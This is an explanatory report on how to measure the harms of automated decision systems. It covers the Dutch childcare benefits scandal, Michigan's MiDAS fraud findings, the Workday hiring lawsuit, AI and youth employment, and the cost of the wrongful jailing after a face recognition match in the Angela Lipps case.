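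Total compensation is a poor measure of what parents lost. The 44,000 parents have each received at least €30,000, which comes to at least €1.3 billion. The total would be €1.9 billion at the average of about €43,000 that CBS cited in 2022. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that the budget for the whole recovery operation is heading towards €12 billion, but that budget doesn't show how much victims received. Payments are also still rising. The government's latest progress report, 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), says further claims for damages are gathering pace. Even a final total would be little guide to the debts, because a parent who lost €2,000 and one who lost a house may both have received the flat sum.

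Treating a reversed decision as harmless would be just as wrong. A register of final decisions might show a withdrawn claim and a balance of zero, but not the years before the withdrawal, when parents lost jobs and homes and fell ill. The same applies to the jailed man and to the people whom Michigan falsely accused of unemployment fraud. The assessor should measure the harm from the first decision until its effects end, and treat the reversal as a partial remedy.

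### Lost children and a matched comparison

The most serious allegation was that the debts had led courts to take children from their parents. The first published count was 1,115 children. It rose to 1,675 for 2015 to 2021, and 555 of those children were still living away from home at the end of 2021, according to GGZ Totaal. Even the higher count left out children who moved without a court ruling. A later update raised the figure again. Weerwind, then minister for legal protection, noted that the number of removals was rising in proportion to the number of children whose parents had been recognized as victims. The count therefore grew mostly because more victims were registered, and it did not show how many removals would have happened without the scandal.

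CBS tried to answer that by comparing victims with two groups of other families. It studied 4,100 families whom the tax office had wronged between 2012 and 2018, and checked whether a court had ordered a child-protection measure, meaning supervision of the family or the transfer of custody to a guardian. Some of these measures involve removing the child, but CBS could not test removals separately with the data it had. The first comparison group was more than 1.2 million families who had received childcare benefit and were not registered as victims. CBS chose the second group from the first by finding the family most similar to each victim on traits such as income, origin and household type, measured before the harm began.

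| Group | Families with a measure within three years |
|---|---|
| Victims | about 4% |
| All other benefit recipients | about 1% |
| Similar families who were not victims | about 4% |

The formula for excess cases gives 4,100 × (4% − 1%), or 123 families, when victims are compared with all other recipients, and zero when they are compared with similar families. Victims were poorer than other recipients and more often single parents, and about 3% of them already had a measure in the year before the tax office wronged them, compared with less than 1% of other recipients. The comparison with similar families is better because the other one counts the effects of earlier poverty as effects of the scandal.

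A difference of zero between two samples does not prove that there was no effect. With 4,100 families in each group, chance alone can move the difference by almost 0.9 percentage points in either direction, so the study could easily have missed about 35 extra families. CBS also had no data on the size of each debt, so it could not test whether a €50,000 bill had an effect that a €1,500 bill did not. It could include only victims whose files the agency had fully assessed, and its three-year window missed families who broke down later. CBS excluded parents recognised as victims by July 2022 from the comparison group, but thousands more were recognised afterwards. If some of them were among the "similar families", the comparison would understate any effect.

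CBS listed most of these limits itself, yet one of its headings stated that being a victim "does not increase" the chance of a measure. In January 2023 three MPs asked a parliamentary committee to hear the statistician Richard Gill, who had serious reservations about the study (Kwint, Azarkan and Omtzigt, 2023, *Verzoek extra expert (prof. Richard Gill) bij gesprek over uithuisplaatsingen*). Eight days later CBS changed three headings to say that it had found no evidence of an increase on average. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Addendum bij brief Bevindingen Inspectie JenV onderzoek naar kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire en jeugdbescherming* shows that the findings stayed the same, so an MP went too far in later telling parliament, in the debate on *Tijdelijke wet uitwisseling persoonsgegevens UHP KOT*, that CBS had been forced to withdraw its conclusion. The headings still mattered because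 both the inspectorate and the minister had repeated the stronger claim.

Hamer's commission interviewed families and reached a very different view. It concluded that in almost all of these families, the scandal had damaged family life so badly that a child was eventually removed. Many of them had lived quietly before the debts arrived. Interviews can reveal a chain of events that a statistical average hides. But the commission set out to study families who had lost children, and it had no comparison group, so it could not estimate how often families with the same debts stayed intact.

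Court files did not settle the question either. Advocatie reported that a study by the judiciary found that money problems were never the only reason for a removal and that other reasons were more prominent. The head of the judiciary's council conceded that the study gave a limited picture. Judges' decisions reflect what social workers told them, and Hamer's commission found that social workers often had not properly analysed the causes of a family's problems. It also found that parents were ashamed of being seen as fraudsters. A file could therefore easily omit debts that had started the family's problems.

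Finding out how many removals the scandal caused would require reopening each case and reading the tax records alongside the child-protection file. The government had promised to reassess every removal, but this will not happen for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). Until the cases are reviewed, an assessor should record the number as unknown rather than as zero or 1,675.

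## Measuring harm to livelihoods

The Dutch parents lost their income support because officials made thousands of wrong decisions about individual families. Livelihood harm, meaning the loss of work, earnings or income support, can also come from a single wrong decision, such as a manager dismissing a warehouse worker because of a faulty productivity score. It can also build up without any wrong decision, when employers gradually hire fewer people because software does part of the work. This last kind of harm appears in no incident report, because nobody can name the people who would have got the jobs.

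In each case people lose income they would otherwise have had, but the evidence differs. An assessor can estimate one worker's loss from her pay slips and job offers, and a large group's loss by reviewing the files. To measure jobs lost gradually to automation, researchers have to compare whole occupations.

### Lost earnings as a present value

Losing a job can reduce a person's earnings for years. A dollar lost ten years from now counts for less than a dollar lost today, because she could have invested today's dollar in the meantime. Economists therefore discount each year's loss before adding them up:

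present value of the loss = sum over all years t of (earnings without the harm − actual earnings) ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here t is the number of years since the harm and r is the discount rate. Suppose the hospital would have hired the rejected nurse at $60,000 a year. Instead she is out of work for eight months, then takes a job in a care home at $45,000 a year, and doesn't reach hospital pay until the fifth year.

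| Year | Pay at the hospital | Actual earnings | Loss | Loss discounted at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 | $42,857 |
| 2 | $60,000 | $45,000 | $15,000 | $13,605 |
| 3 | $60,000 | $52,000 | $8,000 | $6,911 |
| 4 | $60,000 | $56,000 | $4,000 | $3,291 |
| 5 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $300,000 | $228,000 | $72,000 | $66,664 |

If the hospital would certainly have hired her, her loss is about $66,700, or 1.1 years of hospital pay. If it hires only one qualified applicant in ten, the average loss per rejected nurse is about $6,700, and the total for the 400 nurses whose licences the software misread is about $2.7 million. The total is half as large if measured against what the nurses would have earned under the old recruiters, who would have hired 20 of them instead of 40.

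The discount rate greatly affects the value of a long-lasting loss but has little effect on one that ends within five years. A loss of $10,000 a year for 20 years has a present value of about $125,000 at 5% and $164,000 at 2%, so anyone who has to pay compensation has a reason to argue for a high rate.

An assessor should also count lost pension contributions and health insurance. Unemployment benefit reduces the nurse's own loss, but taxpayers pay for it, so the assessor should report the loss both before and after benefits. Someone else presumably got the hospital job, but the assessor shouldn't subtract that person's gain from the nurse's loss, because it doesn't make the nurse any better off. An economist estimating the cost to the whole economy might subtract it.

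It also helps to state the loss in years of previous or expected pay as well as in dollars, because dollars alone can make a banker's month out of work look worse than a cleaner's half-year out of work.

### Lifetime losses after a layoff

An assessor judging a recent dismissal can use studies of past layoffs to estimate how much the worker will lose in future earnings. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used US Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to estimate these losses for men in mass layoffs. On average, the men lost 1.4 years of their previous earnings if the national unemployment rate was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. Both figures are present values over 20 years at a 5% discount rate. For a man who earned $60,000 a year, the losses come to $84,000 and $168,000.

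*Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* reports Davis and von Wachter's estimates that laid-off workers lose 11.0% of the present value of their earnings if the layoff happens in an expansion and 18.6% if it happens in a recession. By this measure, the same layoff is about 1.7 times as severe in a recession, regardless of the employer's conduct.

Later layoffs caused losses similar in size. Workers in Washington State who lost their jobs during the Great Recession were still earning 16% less after five years than a comparison group in stable jobs.

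These averages apply to a fairly narrow group of men who, according to NBER's *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss*, were under 50 and had spent at least three years in the job they lost. A warehouse worker dismissed after ten years might lose a similar amount, although he wouldn't be competing with hundreds of former colleagues for work. A worker dismissed after three months has less seniority to lose. The figures are of little use for estimating the harm to the rejected nurse, who never had the job.

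Average estimates of lost earnings could be too low for layoffs caused by AI. Earnings recover differently for laid-off workers who stay in their occupation and those who have to switch, and a technology that shrinks a whole occupation forces more workers to switch. Nobody has yet followed workers laid off because of AI for long enough to know whether they lose more.

### Job loss and early death

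Workers who lose their jobs lose earnings and may also die earlier. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the earnings records of Pennsylvania workers from the 1970s and 1980s to death records from 1980 to 2006. Among men with high seniority, death rates in the year after a layoff were 50% to 100% higher than expected. The effect then fell sharply, but death rates were still 10% to 15% higher 20 years after the layoff. A man who lost his job at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy if that increase lasted for the rest of his life.

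The first-year increase is smaller in absolute terms than the percentage suggests. If three in every 1,000 men of that age die in an ordinary year, an increase of 50% to 100% would mean 1.5 to 3 extra deaths per 1,000 laid-off men. Most of the lost life expectancy comes from the smaller increase that continues into old age, when death rates are much higher. The estimate of 1.0 to 1.5 years therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the increase never fades.

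Sick people may be more likely to lose their jobs, which could explain the effect. Sullivan and von Wachter (2007) addressed this in two ways in *Mortality, Mass-Layoffs, and Career Outcomes*, an earlier version of the study. They studied mass layoffs, which depend more on the state of the firm than on any one worker's health. The effect remained when they also grouped laid-off workers with colleagues who had kept their jobs, so that a firm's choice of whom to dismiss could not produce the result.

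They estimated that lower average earnings could explain 50% to 75% of the long-term increase in deaths, and unstable earnings about 20%. If so, replacing lost income quickly might prevent some of those deaths, while a payment ten years later would prevent far fewer.

The mortality figures are even harder to apply to other workers than the earnings figures. Sullivan and von Wachter found little effect among workers close to retirement. They also cite a Swedish study that found extra deaths for up to ten years after workplaces closed, and a Finnish one that found none. Most European countries have universal health insurance and more generous unemployment benefits than the United States, where people who lose their jobs can also lose their health cover. An assessor can't infer deaths from the unemployment rate either, since research on US states found that fewer people die in downturns, partly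 because there are fewer car accidents.

An estimate of about one lost year of life is reasonable for a long-serving American man in his forties who loses his job in a mass layoff. For anyone else, the range of estimates should start at zero. Measuring harm in money also leaves out non-fatal suffering, which surveys of life satisfaction can partly capture.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

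In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The state wanted to reduce fraud, work more efficiently and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the agency ran six years of earlier claims through the system, so people could face accusations over benefits from as far back as 2007.

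The state later admitted that no human had double-checked the system's conclusions and that it had automatically charged large fines and penalties, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. People lost their benefits, and the state also took money from them. The attorney general's announcement, *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (State of Michigan, 2022), refers to the wrongful seizure of paychecks, tax refunds and other assets without due process.

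Published error rates for MiDAS range from 70% to 93%, mainly because they cover different cases. The 93% comes from an initial state review and, according to InsuranceNewsNet, applies to findings that no human had reviewed. The state auditor found that only 8% of fraud findings stood on appeal, an error rate of 92%, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The 70% comes from the widest review, which covered more than 62,000 penalty cases that had not been appealed. The agency reversed about 44,000 of them, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

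Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) says the review reversed 85% of the accusations, which doesn't fit the figure of 44,000 reversals. It also says the 62,784 cases involved 49,910 people. If the 44,000 reversals were spread evenly, they affected about 35,000 people. A lawyer for the accused had expected more than 35,000 to be entitled to reversals, and the usual estimate is 40,000.

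All these rates measure how often an accusation was wrong, not what share of all claimants the state wrongly accused or how much real fraud the system missed.

The auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. Their failure to appeal therefore isn't good evidence that they were guilty, either. In a federal court settlement, the state agreed to make sure that claimants learn of an accusation and have time to respond, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017).

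### What repayment did not reach

After the review, the state refunded $20.8 million, or about $470 for each reversed case. But a refund returns only money the state had already collected, so these figures don't account for the months someone spent with a large bill and no benefits.

A separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in 2015. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs were entitled to monetary compensation, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. Michigan Public (2022) noted that not everyone the state had wrongly accused would be eligible. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, claimants needed a fraud finding from between October 2013 and August 2015, and the state must have seized their pay or other assets on or after March 9, 2015. The settlement therefore paid nothing to people whose only seizures came before March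 9, though they had suffered the same harm.

The University of Michigan's Ford School reports that the plaintiffs would receive more than 100% of what the agency had falsely claimed they owed, after a wait of nearly nine years. Under the present-value formula with a 5% discount rate, a state that took $5,000 would have to pay back about $7,760 nine years later, or 155% of the original amount, to make up for the delay alone.

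Even 155% would not cover later losses caused by the first one. If a family missed its rent because the state had taken a paycheck, and then lost its home, the calculation should also include the cost of moving and any lost work. The accusations also caused anxiety, which Bridge Michigan reported continued after the state announced its findings. Some people also faced criminal charges, which the state dropped in July 2017.

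An assessor should therefore add up the benefits withheld, the money seized and the extra costs, subtract repayments, and discount every amount from the date it was lost or paid.

### Why a rejected applicant's loss is hard to measure

Harm from hiring software is harder to measure than the harm in Michigan, where the agency knew whom it had accused and how much it had taken. An employer has no record of what a rejected applicant lost, and she may not know that software played any part. The employer might also have rejected her without the software, or she might have found a better job the following week.

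A biased hiring tool may do most of its damage by making the search for work longer. Suppose someone has a 2% chance of getting a job from each application, so she can expect to send about 50. If every employer she applies to uses the same software and it halves her chance to 1%, she can expect to send about 100. At five applications a week, her search takes 20 weeks instead of ten. If she would have earned $60,000 a year, the extra ten weeks cost her about $11,500. No single rejection accounts for that loss, because she would probably have been turned down for any given job even without the software.

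Researchers could get a better estimate by comparing applicants who scored just above an employer's cut-off with those who scored just below it. The two groups should be almost identical apart from the interview, so a later gap in their earnings would show how much rejection cost applicants near the cut-off. Researchers would need the tool's scores and several years of earnings records, and New York's Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to publish either.

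### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplies recruitment software to many large employers, in 2023, alleging that its AI system for recommending applicants discriminates by race, age and disability. Four other plaintiffs over 40 say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were rejected almost every time without an interview, according to a 2025 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

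In that order, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. The legal standard at this stage is low, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), and employers usually ask the court to reverse such a decision after the two sides exchange evidence.

Workday told the court that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected using its tools during the relevant period. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) notes that the collective could therefore have hundreds of millions of members. But the number of rejections is almost no help in estimating how many people missed out on a job because of the software. If the software wrongly rejected one in 100 of these applications, and one in 50 of those would otherwise have succeeded, applicants missed out on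 220,000 jobs. If the figures were one in 1,000 and one in 200, they missed out on 5,500. Nobody outside the company has the data to choose between those guesses, and the true figure could be zero.

Even finding the people affected is difficult. The court worried that revealing Workday's customer list could hurt the company, so its *Notice of Tentative Ruling* proposed that applicants type in the employers' names themselves. Someone who had sent out hundreds of applications would have to remember where they went. The deadline for joining the lawsuit was March 7, 2026, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026) by Wiggins Childs, the plaintiffs' lawyers.

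Workday denies the allegations and says that its tools look only at job qualifications and don't make hiring decisions. If recruiters ignored the tools' recommendations, the software kept nobody from getting a job. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, Lin has said that a low score could count as a recommendation against hiring, but left open how much weight such recommendations carry.

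The case grew on June 22, 2026, when Lin let claims under California law go ahead, along with a claim that the software can screen out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. If the plaintiffs are right about employment gaps, one unfair rejection could make the next more likely by lengthening the gap.

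Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports a June ruling that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the plaintiffs won't see some of the most useful evidence. On July 6 the judge refused to let Workday appeal early against a ruling that job applicants can sue under federal age discrimination law over a tool's unequal effects. So far the court has decided which claims may proceed, but not whether the software discriminated or what any applicant lost.

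### Jobs that disappear gradually

Automation can harm workers even when there is no rejection to investigate. Collections of AI incidents contain almost no job losses, so economists use employment and payroll records instead. They usually rank occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks it could do or assist with, and then compare employment in the more and less exposed ones. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) explains that AI may replace workers whose tasks it can do, but may also raise productivity and so increase demand for labour.

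Research published in 2026 has produced mixed results. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studied the payrolls of US firms that use the payroll company ADP. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues), written for the Banque de France, the country's central bank, looked at hiring in France. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette), written for Statistics Canada, examined employment across occupations.

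| Study | Main finding | Why it can't show that AI was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, US, to June 2026 | Employment of workers aged 22–25 in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed ones | The gap shrinks after allowing for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT |
| Bergeaud and colleagues, France, since late 2022 | Permanent hires of young people fell more in exposed occupations | Fewer people left their jobs too, and total employment at heavy users of AI was not clearly different |
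| Mehdi and Frenette, Canada, to December 2025 | Employment generally grew, whatever the exposure | The pandemic's aftermath, population changes and trade tensions may have affected the trends |

The American study has the most detailed data, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers each month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. The 19% gap comes from dividing 0.89 by 1.10, which gives 0.81, or 19% less than 1. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

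Firms hired fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI, but they didn't dismiss more of them. The loss therefore fell on people who were not hired, and they have no dismissal letter to show an assessor.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. In a sample of firms going back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The gap shrank to 9 points after allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation, and to 8 after also allowing for interest rates and remote work. Chance could plausibly explain the remaining 8 points. But controlling for education might remove part of a real effect, since AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that graduates learn from books.

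Some evidence does point to AI. The declines for young workers were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to carry out tasks, and did not follow the same pattern where people mostly use it to help with their own work. The gap has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. AI seems a likely contributor, but the study can't establish how much of the 19% AI explains.

The 19% also doesn't translate directly into lost jobs. The two most exposed fifths employed about 57% of workers in this age group in 2022, so the gap of 21 percentage points amounts to about 12% of the group's total employment. Yet that total fell by only about 2%. Some young people who would have become programmers probably took less exposed jobs instead, which lowers employment in the more exposed jobs and raises it in the less exposed ones. These people may have earned less than they would have as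 programmers, but they still had a salary.

The French figures are also hard to interpret. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% drop in junior hiring in office jobs. The missing contracts don't mean that 75,000 young people are out of work, because firms have fewer posts to fill when fewer people leave. Journal du Net also notes that jobs people can do from home tend to be easier to automate, which makes it hard to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. In the American data, though, allowing for remote work alone made little difference.

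The evidence that AI is to blame is weakest in Canada. Mehdi and Frenette note that some of the trends they found began before AI tools became widely available. Statistics Canada has found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. In *The Weakest Link*, Royer and Tapp (2026) found that weak hiring explained more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment, and that the problem was concentrated among teenagers. Teenagers mostly work in places such as shops and restaurants, where chatbots can do little of the job. Still, the Bank of Canada found that since 2019 unemployed people have found it harder to get work in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others, while rates of leaving or losing a job have stayed about equal.

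The Canadian and American results can both be right. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the American sample, so even a large fall in their employment would barely change the total. A study of overall employment can rule out mass displacement, but it could easily miss harm to one age group. DG Trésor concluded in June that research could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time had passed and firms' use of AI was still modest.

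For now, an assessor should record the number of jobs lost to AI as a range that starts at zero. The loss to each person is easier to estimate. A graduate who starts a $50,000 job a year late, with no other work in the meantime, loses $50,000 before discounting. The total loss may be larger, because people who enter the labour market in a bad year can earn less for years afterwards, according to research cited by Sullivan and von Wachter.

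## Measuring loss of liberty

Loss of liberty covers arrest, detention and other restrictions on a person's freedom. A day in jail has no market price, whereas a graduate's lost year of work can be measured by salary, so an assessor starts by counting days. The natural unit is the person-day, meaning one person held for one day. The man jailed for nine days because of the false match lost nine person-days. If a faulty system sends ten people to jail for 15 days each, they lose 150 person-days.

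Ten people held for a combined 150 days lose as many person-days as one person held for 150 days, but the two cases are very different. The ten were each arrested and spent a first night in a cell, and all of them may now have an arrest record that employers and landlords can find. Most of them probably still had a home to return to, though, while someone held for five months may have missed five rent payments. An assessor should therefore report the number of people and the length of each detention alongside the total.

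A count of days also leaves out the conditions of detention, which are worse if the person goes without prescribed medicine. Much of the damage may come after release, if the person has lost a job, a home or custody of a child. These losses need to be recorded separately, as the present value of lost earnings, the cost of replacing the home and its contents, and the length of any separation from the child.

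### Restrictions short of custody

Many errors restrict people without jailing them. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes two British cases. Staff at a London supermarket ordered Warren Rajah to leave after a face recognition alert about somebody else. He had to send the system's supplier his passport and a photograph to confirm that he was not on a watchlist. A Cardiff shop barred Byron Long for supposedly stealing £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit, when he had paid for a £7 packet of cat treats. The supplier blamed human error in both cases. The shops offered vouchers of £75 and £25.

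Neither man lost even one person-day of liberty. Rajah's removal took minutes, but it happened in front of other customers, and he had to prove his innocence. Such cases are better recorded by the number of people affected, the length of the restriction and what it stopped them from doing.

The same record can be used for electronic monitoring and travel bans. An ankle tag with a 12-hour curfew confines someone to their home for half of every day and may rule out night shifts. A month-long travel ban does far more harm to someone whose mother is dying abroad than to someone with no plans to travel. There is no accepted way to convert these restrictions into days in jail, so an assessor who invents a rate, such as four tagged days to one jail day, should also show the results without it.

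Police stops are the hardest to count because they are so brief. London's Metropolitan Police reported "just one false alert" from almost half a million faces scanned by its cameras in a pilot in Croydon. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, cautions that nobody outside the force could check this because the force had not released the full evaluation. If the figure is right, false alerts in the pilot led to at most one mistaken stop. Someone who considers the scanning itself a harm would count almost half a million cases.

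### Relative harm valuation

In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) measured the harm of jail without using money. They asked when preventing a future crime justifies jailing someone who is awaiting trial. US constitutional law allows this when the government's interest in safety outweighs the person's interest in liberty, but provides no method for comparing the two.

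In relative harm valuation, researchers ask people which of two harms they would rather suffer. Respondents imagine themselves as both the detainee and the victim of a crime. Some questions ask for a length of time, such as how long in jail would be as bad as being burgled. Others offer a choice, for instance between spending a month in jail and being burgled.

| Crime | Time in jail that the median respondent considered equally bad |
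|---|---|
| Burglary | 1 day |
| Robbery | 3 days |
| Aggravated assault | 1 month |

The median is the middle answer, so at least half the respondents thought a day in jail was as bad as a burglary or worse. The results were very consistent across race, gender and social class. On this scale, the man's nine days in jail were worse than a robbery but not as bad as an aggravated assault.

Stevenson and Mayson used the results to test whether courts can justify detention by predicting crime. In studies of one widely used risk assessment tool, people in the highest risk group had only a 2.5% chance of being rearrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would therefore have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such offence. By the median answer, that would do as much harm as 40 aggravated assaults. Rearrests don't include crimes that the police never solve, so this calculation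 understates the benefit of detention. But even if only one violent offence in four led to an arrest, the court would have to jail ten people to prevent one offence.

Some people would count the detainee's suffering for less because an accused person may be guilty. Stevenson and Mayson admit that this intuition is strong but find it hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. The intuition doesn't apply when the police have detained the wrong person.

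### How far to trust the answers

Most people have never spent a night in jail, and their picture of it may come from television, so they may misjudge how bad it is. The best evidence against this worry is that respondents who had been in jail gave similar answers. This evidence is not conclusive, because the people jail harmed most, through suicide, addiction or homelessness, are less likely to answer surveys, and those who do answer rely on memory.

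The wording of a question could affect answers as much as the respondent's experience does. Respondents may think in months if the question mentions a month, whereas they choose their own scale if it is open. "Aggravated assault" is a legal term that usually means an attack with a weapon or one that causes serious injury. A respondent who pictures a bar fight will equate it with less time in jail than they would if they knew the definition, and the survey will then overstate the harm of jail.

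A median also doesn't show how much people disagree. Stevenson and Mayson note that other studies using the method found a surprising aversion to confinement among "a sizable portion" of respondents, which implies that the rest minded it less. The median does have the advantage of not being distorted by a few people who would accept almost any crime to avoid one night in jail. But an assessor who relies on it should also look at the quarter of respondents who feared jail most and the quarter who feared it least.

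The survey gives little guidance on long detentions. If every month were equally bad, 150 days would be as bad as five aggravated assaults. Later months might be easier, because people get used to jail, or harder, because that is when they lose their homes. Respondents may also have been thinking of a lost job when they answered. If so, an assessor who adds lost earnings counts the same harm twice.

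None of these problems is large enough to make a short jail stay trivial. Even if respondents exaggerated threefold, nine days in jail would still be as bad as a robbery. The survey is a sound basis for ranking detention against crimes, but its exact rates are weakly supported. In principle, the same kind of question could compare jail with a lost job or a risk of death.

### Payments, court awards and lost earnings

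Governments put a price on lost liberty when they compensate people for it. In 2020 Germany set a flat payment of €75 for each day in custody, on top of any financial loss the person can prove. The US federal government pays people wrongly convicted of a federal crime up to $50,000 for each year in prison, or $100,000 if they were sentenced to death. Texas pays $80,000 a year plus an annuity. Both American schemes require an overturned conviction, so an innocent person who spends five months in jail awaiting trial and then goes home gets nothing from either.

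English courts award the most per hour for the start of a detention. In *Thompson v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1997), the Court of Appeal gave juries guideline figures for basic damages against the police: about £500 for the first hour, about £3,000 in total for the first 24 hours, and a falling daily rate after that. The remaining 23 hours of the first day therefore average about £109 each. The court set a higher rate for the start because being arrested is a shock, and it also wanted to keep the awards in proportion to those for physical injuries. Later courts have raised the figures for inflation.

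Economists have measured how detention affects employment. *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) studied defendants in Philadelphia and Miami. Courts there assigned cases to bail judges roughly at random, so the researchers could compare similar defendants who were assigned to lenient and strict judges. Release within three days raised the chance of having a formal job three to four years later by 9.4 percentage points, from about 38%. *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021) put the average loss at almost $30,000 in earnings and government benefits over a working life. Many of these defendants earned little before their arrest, so somebody with a steady job could lose much more.

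Converting the survey answers into dollars requires putting a dollar value on crime, which Stevenson and Mayson set out to avoid doing. McCollister, French and Fang, in *The Cost of Crime to Society* (2010), estimated that an aggravated assault costs about $107,000 in 2008 dollars, most of it for the victim's pain, suffering and risk of death.

| Yardstick | Value of 150 days | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
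| German flat payment | €11,250 | Same rate for the first day as for the last |
| US federal payment | Up to about $20,500 | Nothing without a conviction |
| Texas lump sum | About $32,900 | Nothing without a conviction |
| English guideline | Over £3,000, and well below £450,000 | No fixed rate after the first day |
| Lost earnings and benefits | Almost $30,000 | An average that ignores the length of detention |
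| Survey | Five aggravated assaults, or about $535,000 | Assumes that every month is equally bad |

The survey figure is about 26 times the federal payment. Some of this gap comes from the dollar value assigned to the crime. If an assessor uses the survey's answer for robbery instead of assault, with the same researchers' estimate of about $42,000 per robbery, 150 days come to about $2.1 million, four times the figure based on assault.

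The measures disagree mainly because they capture different things. A statutory payment reflects what a legislature was willing to spend. Lost earnings are low for anyone who earned little, so using them would make jailing a poor person look almost harmless. The survey comes closest to severity as the detainee experiences it, but its dollar value is too unstable to use. For a detention of this length, it is better to report the 150 days, the survey comparison and the itemised financial losses separately than to pick one figure from the table.

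### Angela Lipps and the Fargo bank frauds

In July 2025, police in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps for bank frauds in Fargo, North Dakota. According to her legal complaint, she had never been to North Dakota. The case began in neighbouring West Fargo, where police were investigating a similar fraud. They ran photos from the suspects' fake identity cards through their own face recognition software, which returned Lipps as a possible match (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026).

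Fargo's detectives received her name and assumed that West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance photos of the woman in the bank, but nobody had. A more accurate algorithm would not have fixed this mistake. A thief can carry a card with someone else's face on it, so even a correct match to the card would not have identified the thief. West Fargo's police decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case.

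The Fargo police sent the case to prosecutors on 2 June. The prosecutors issued charges on 1 July, and a judge then signed a warrant and authorised extradition. *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026) reproduces the police department's timeline, which shows how long each stage of the woman's detention lasted.

| Stage | Dates in 2025 | Days |
|---|---|---|
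| Jail in Tennessee | 14 July to 30 October | 108 |
| Jail in North Dakota before Fargo police knew she was there | 30 October to 5 December | 36 |
| Jail in North Dakota after they knew | 5 December to 23 December | 18 |
| Total | | 162 |

News reports often round her detention up to six months. A detective interviewed her on 19 December, 158 days after her arrest. Her lawyer had supplied bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). She was released on 23 December according to the police, or 24 December according to the complaint.

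The false match may not have caused all 162 days in jail. ABC News reports that during part of her time in Tennessee, authorities there were dealing with alleged probation violations from an earlier, unrelated case. FindLaw, a legal information site, attributes the long wait to her attempt to fight extradition. The count should include days she spent contesting extradition, since without the false charge she would have had nothing to contest, but exclude any days she would have spent in jail anyway over the probation matter. A fair range is therefore from 54 days, counting only her time in North Dakota, to 162.

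Lipps could not pay the $100,000 bond that would have freed her before trial. By the time she got out, she says, she had lost her home, her car and her other belongings. She also says the jails withheld her medication and dentures. She had no way to get home from North Dakota, and Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) adds that she had only four cents and no coat. Ratanpal (2026), in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, reports that Lipps claims lasting anxiety and panic attacks.

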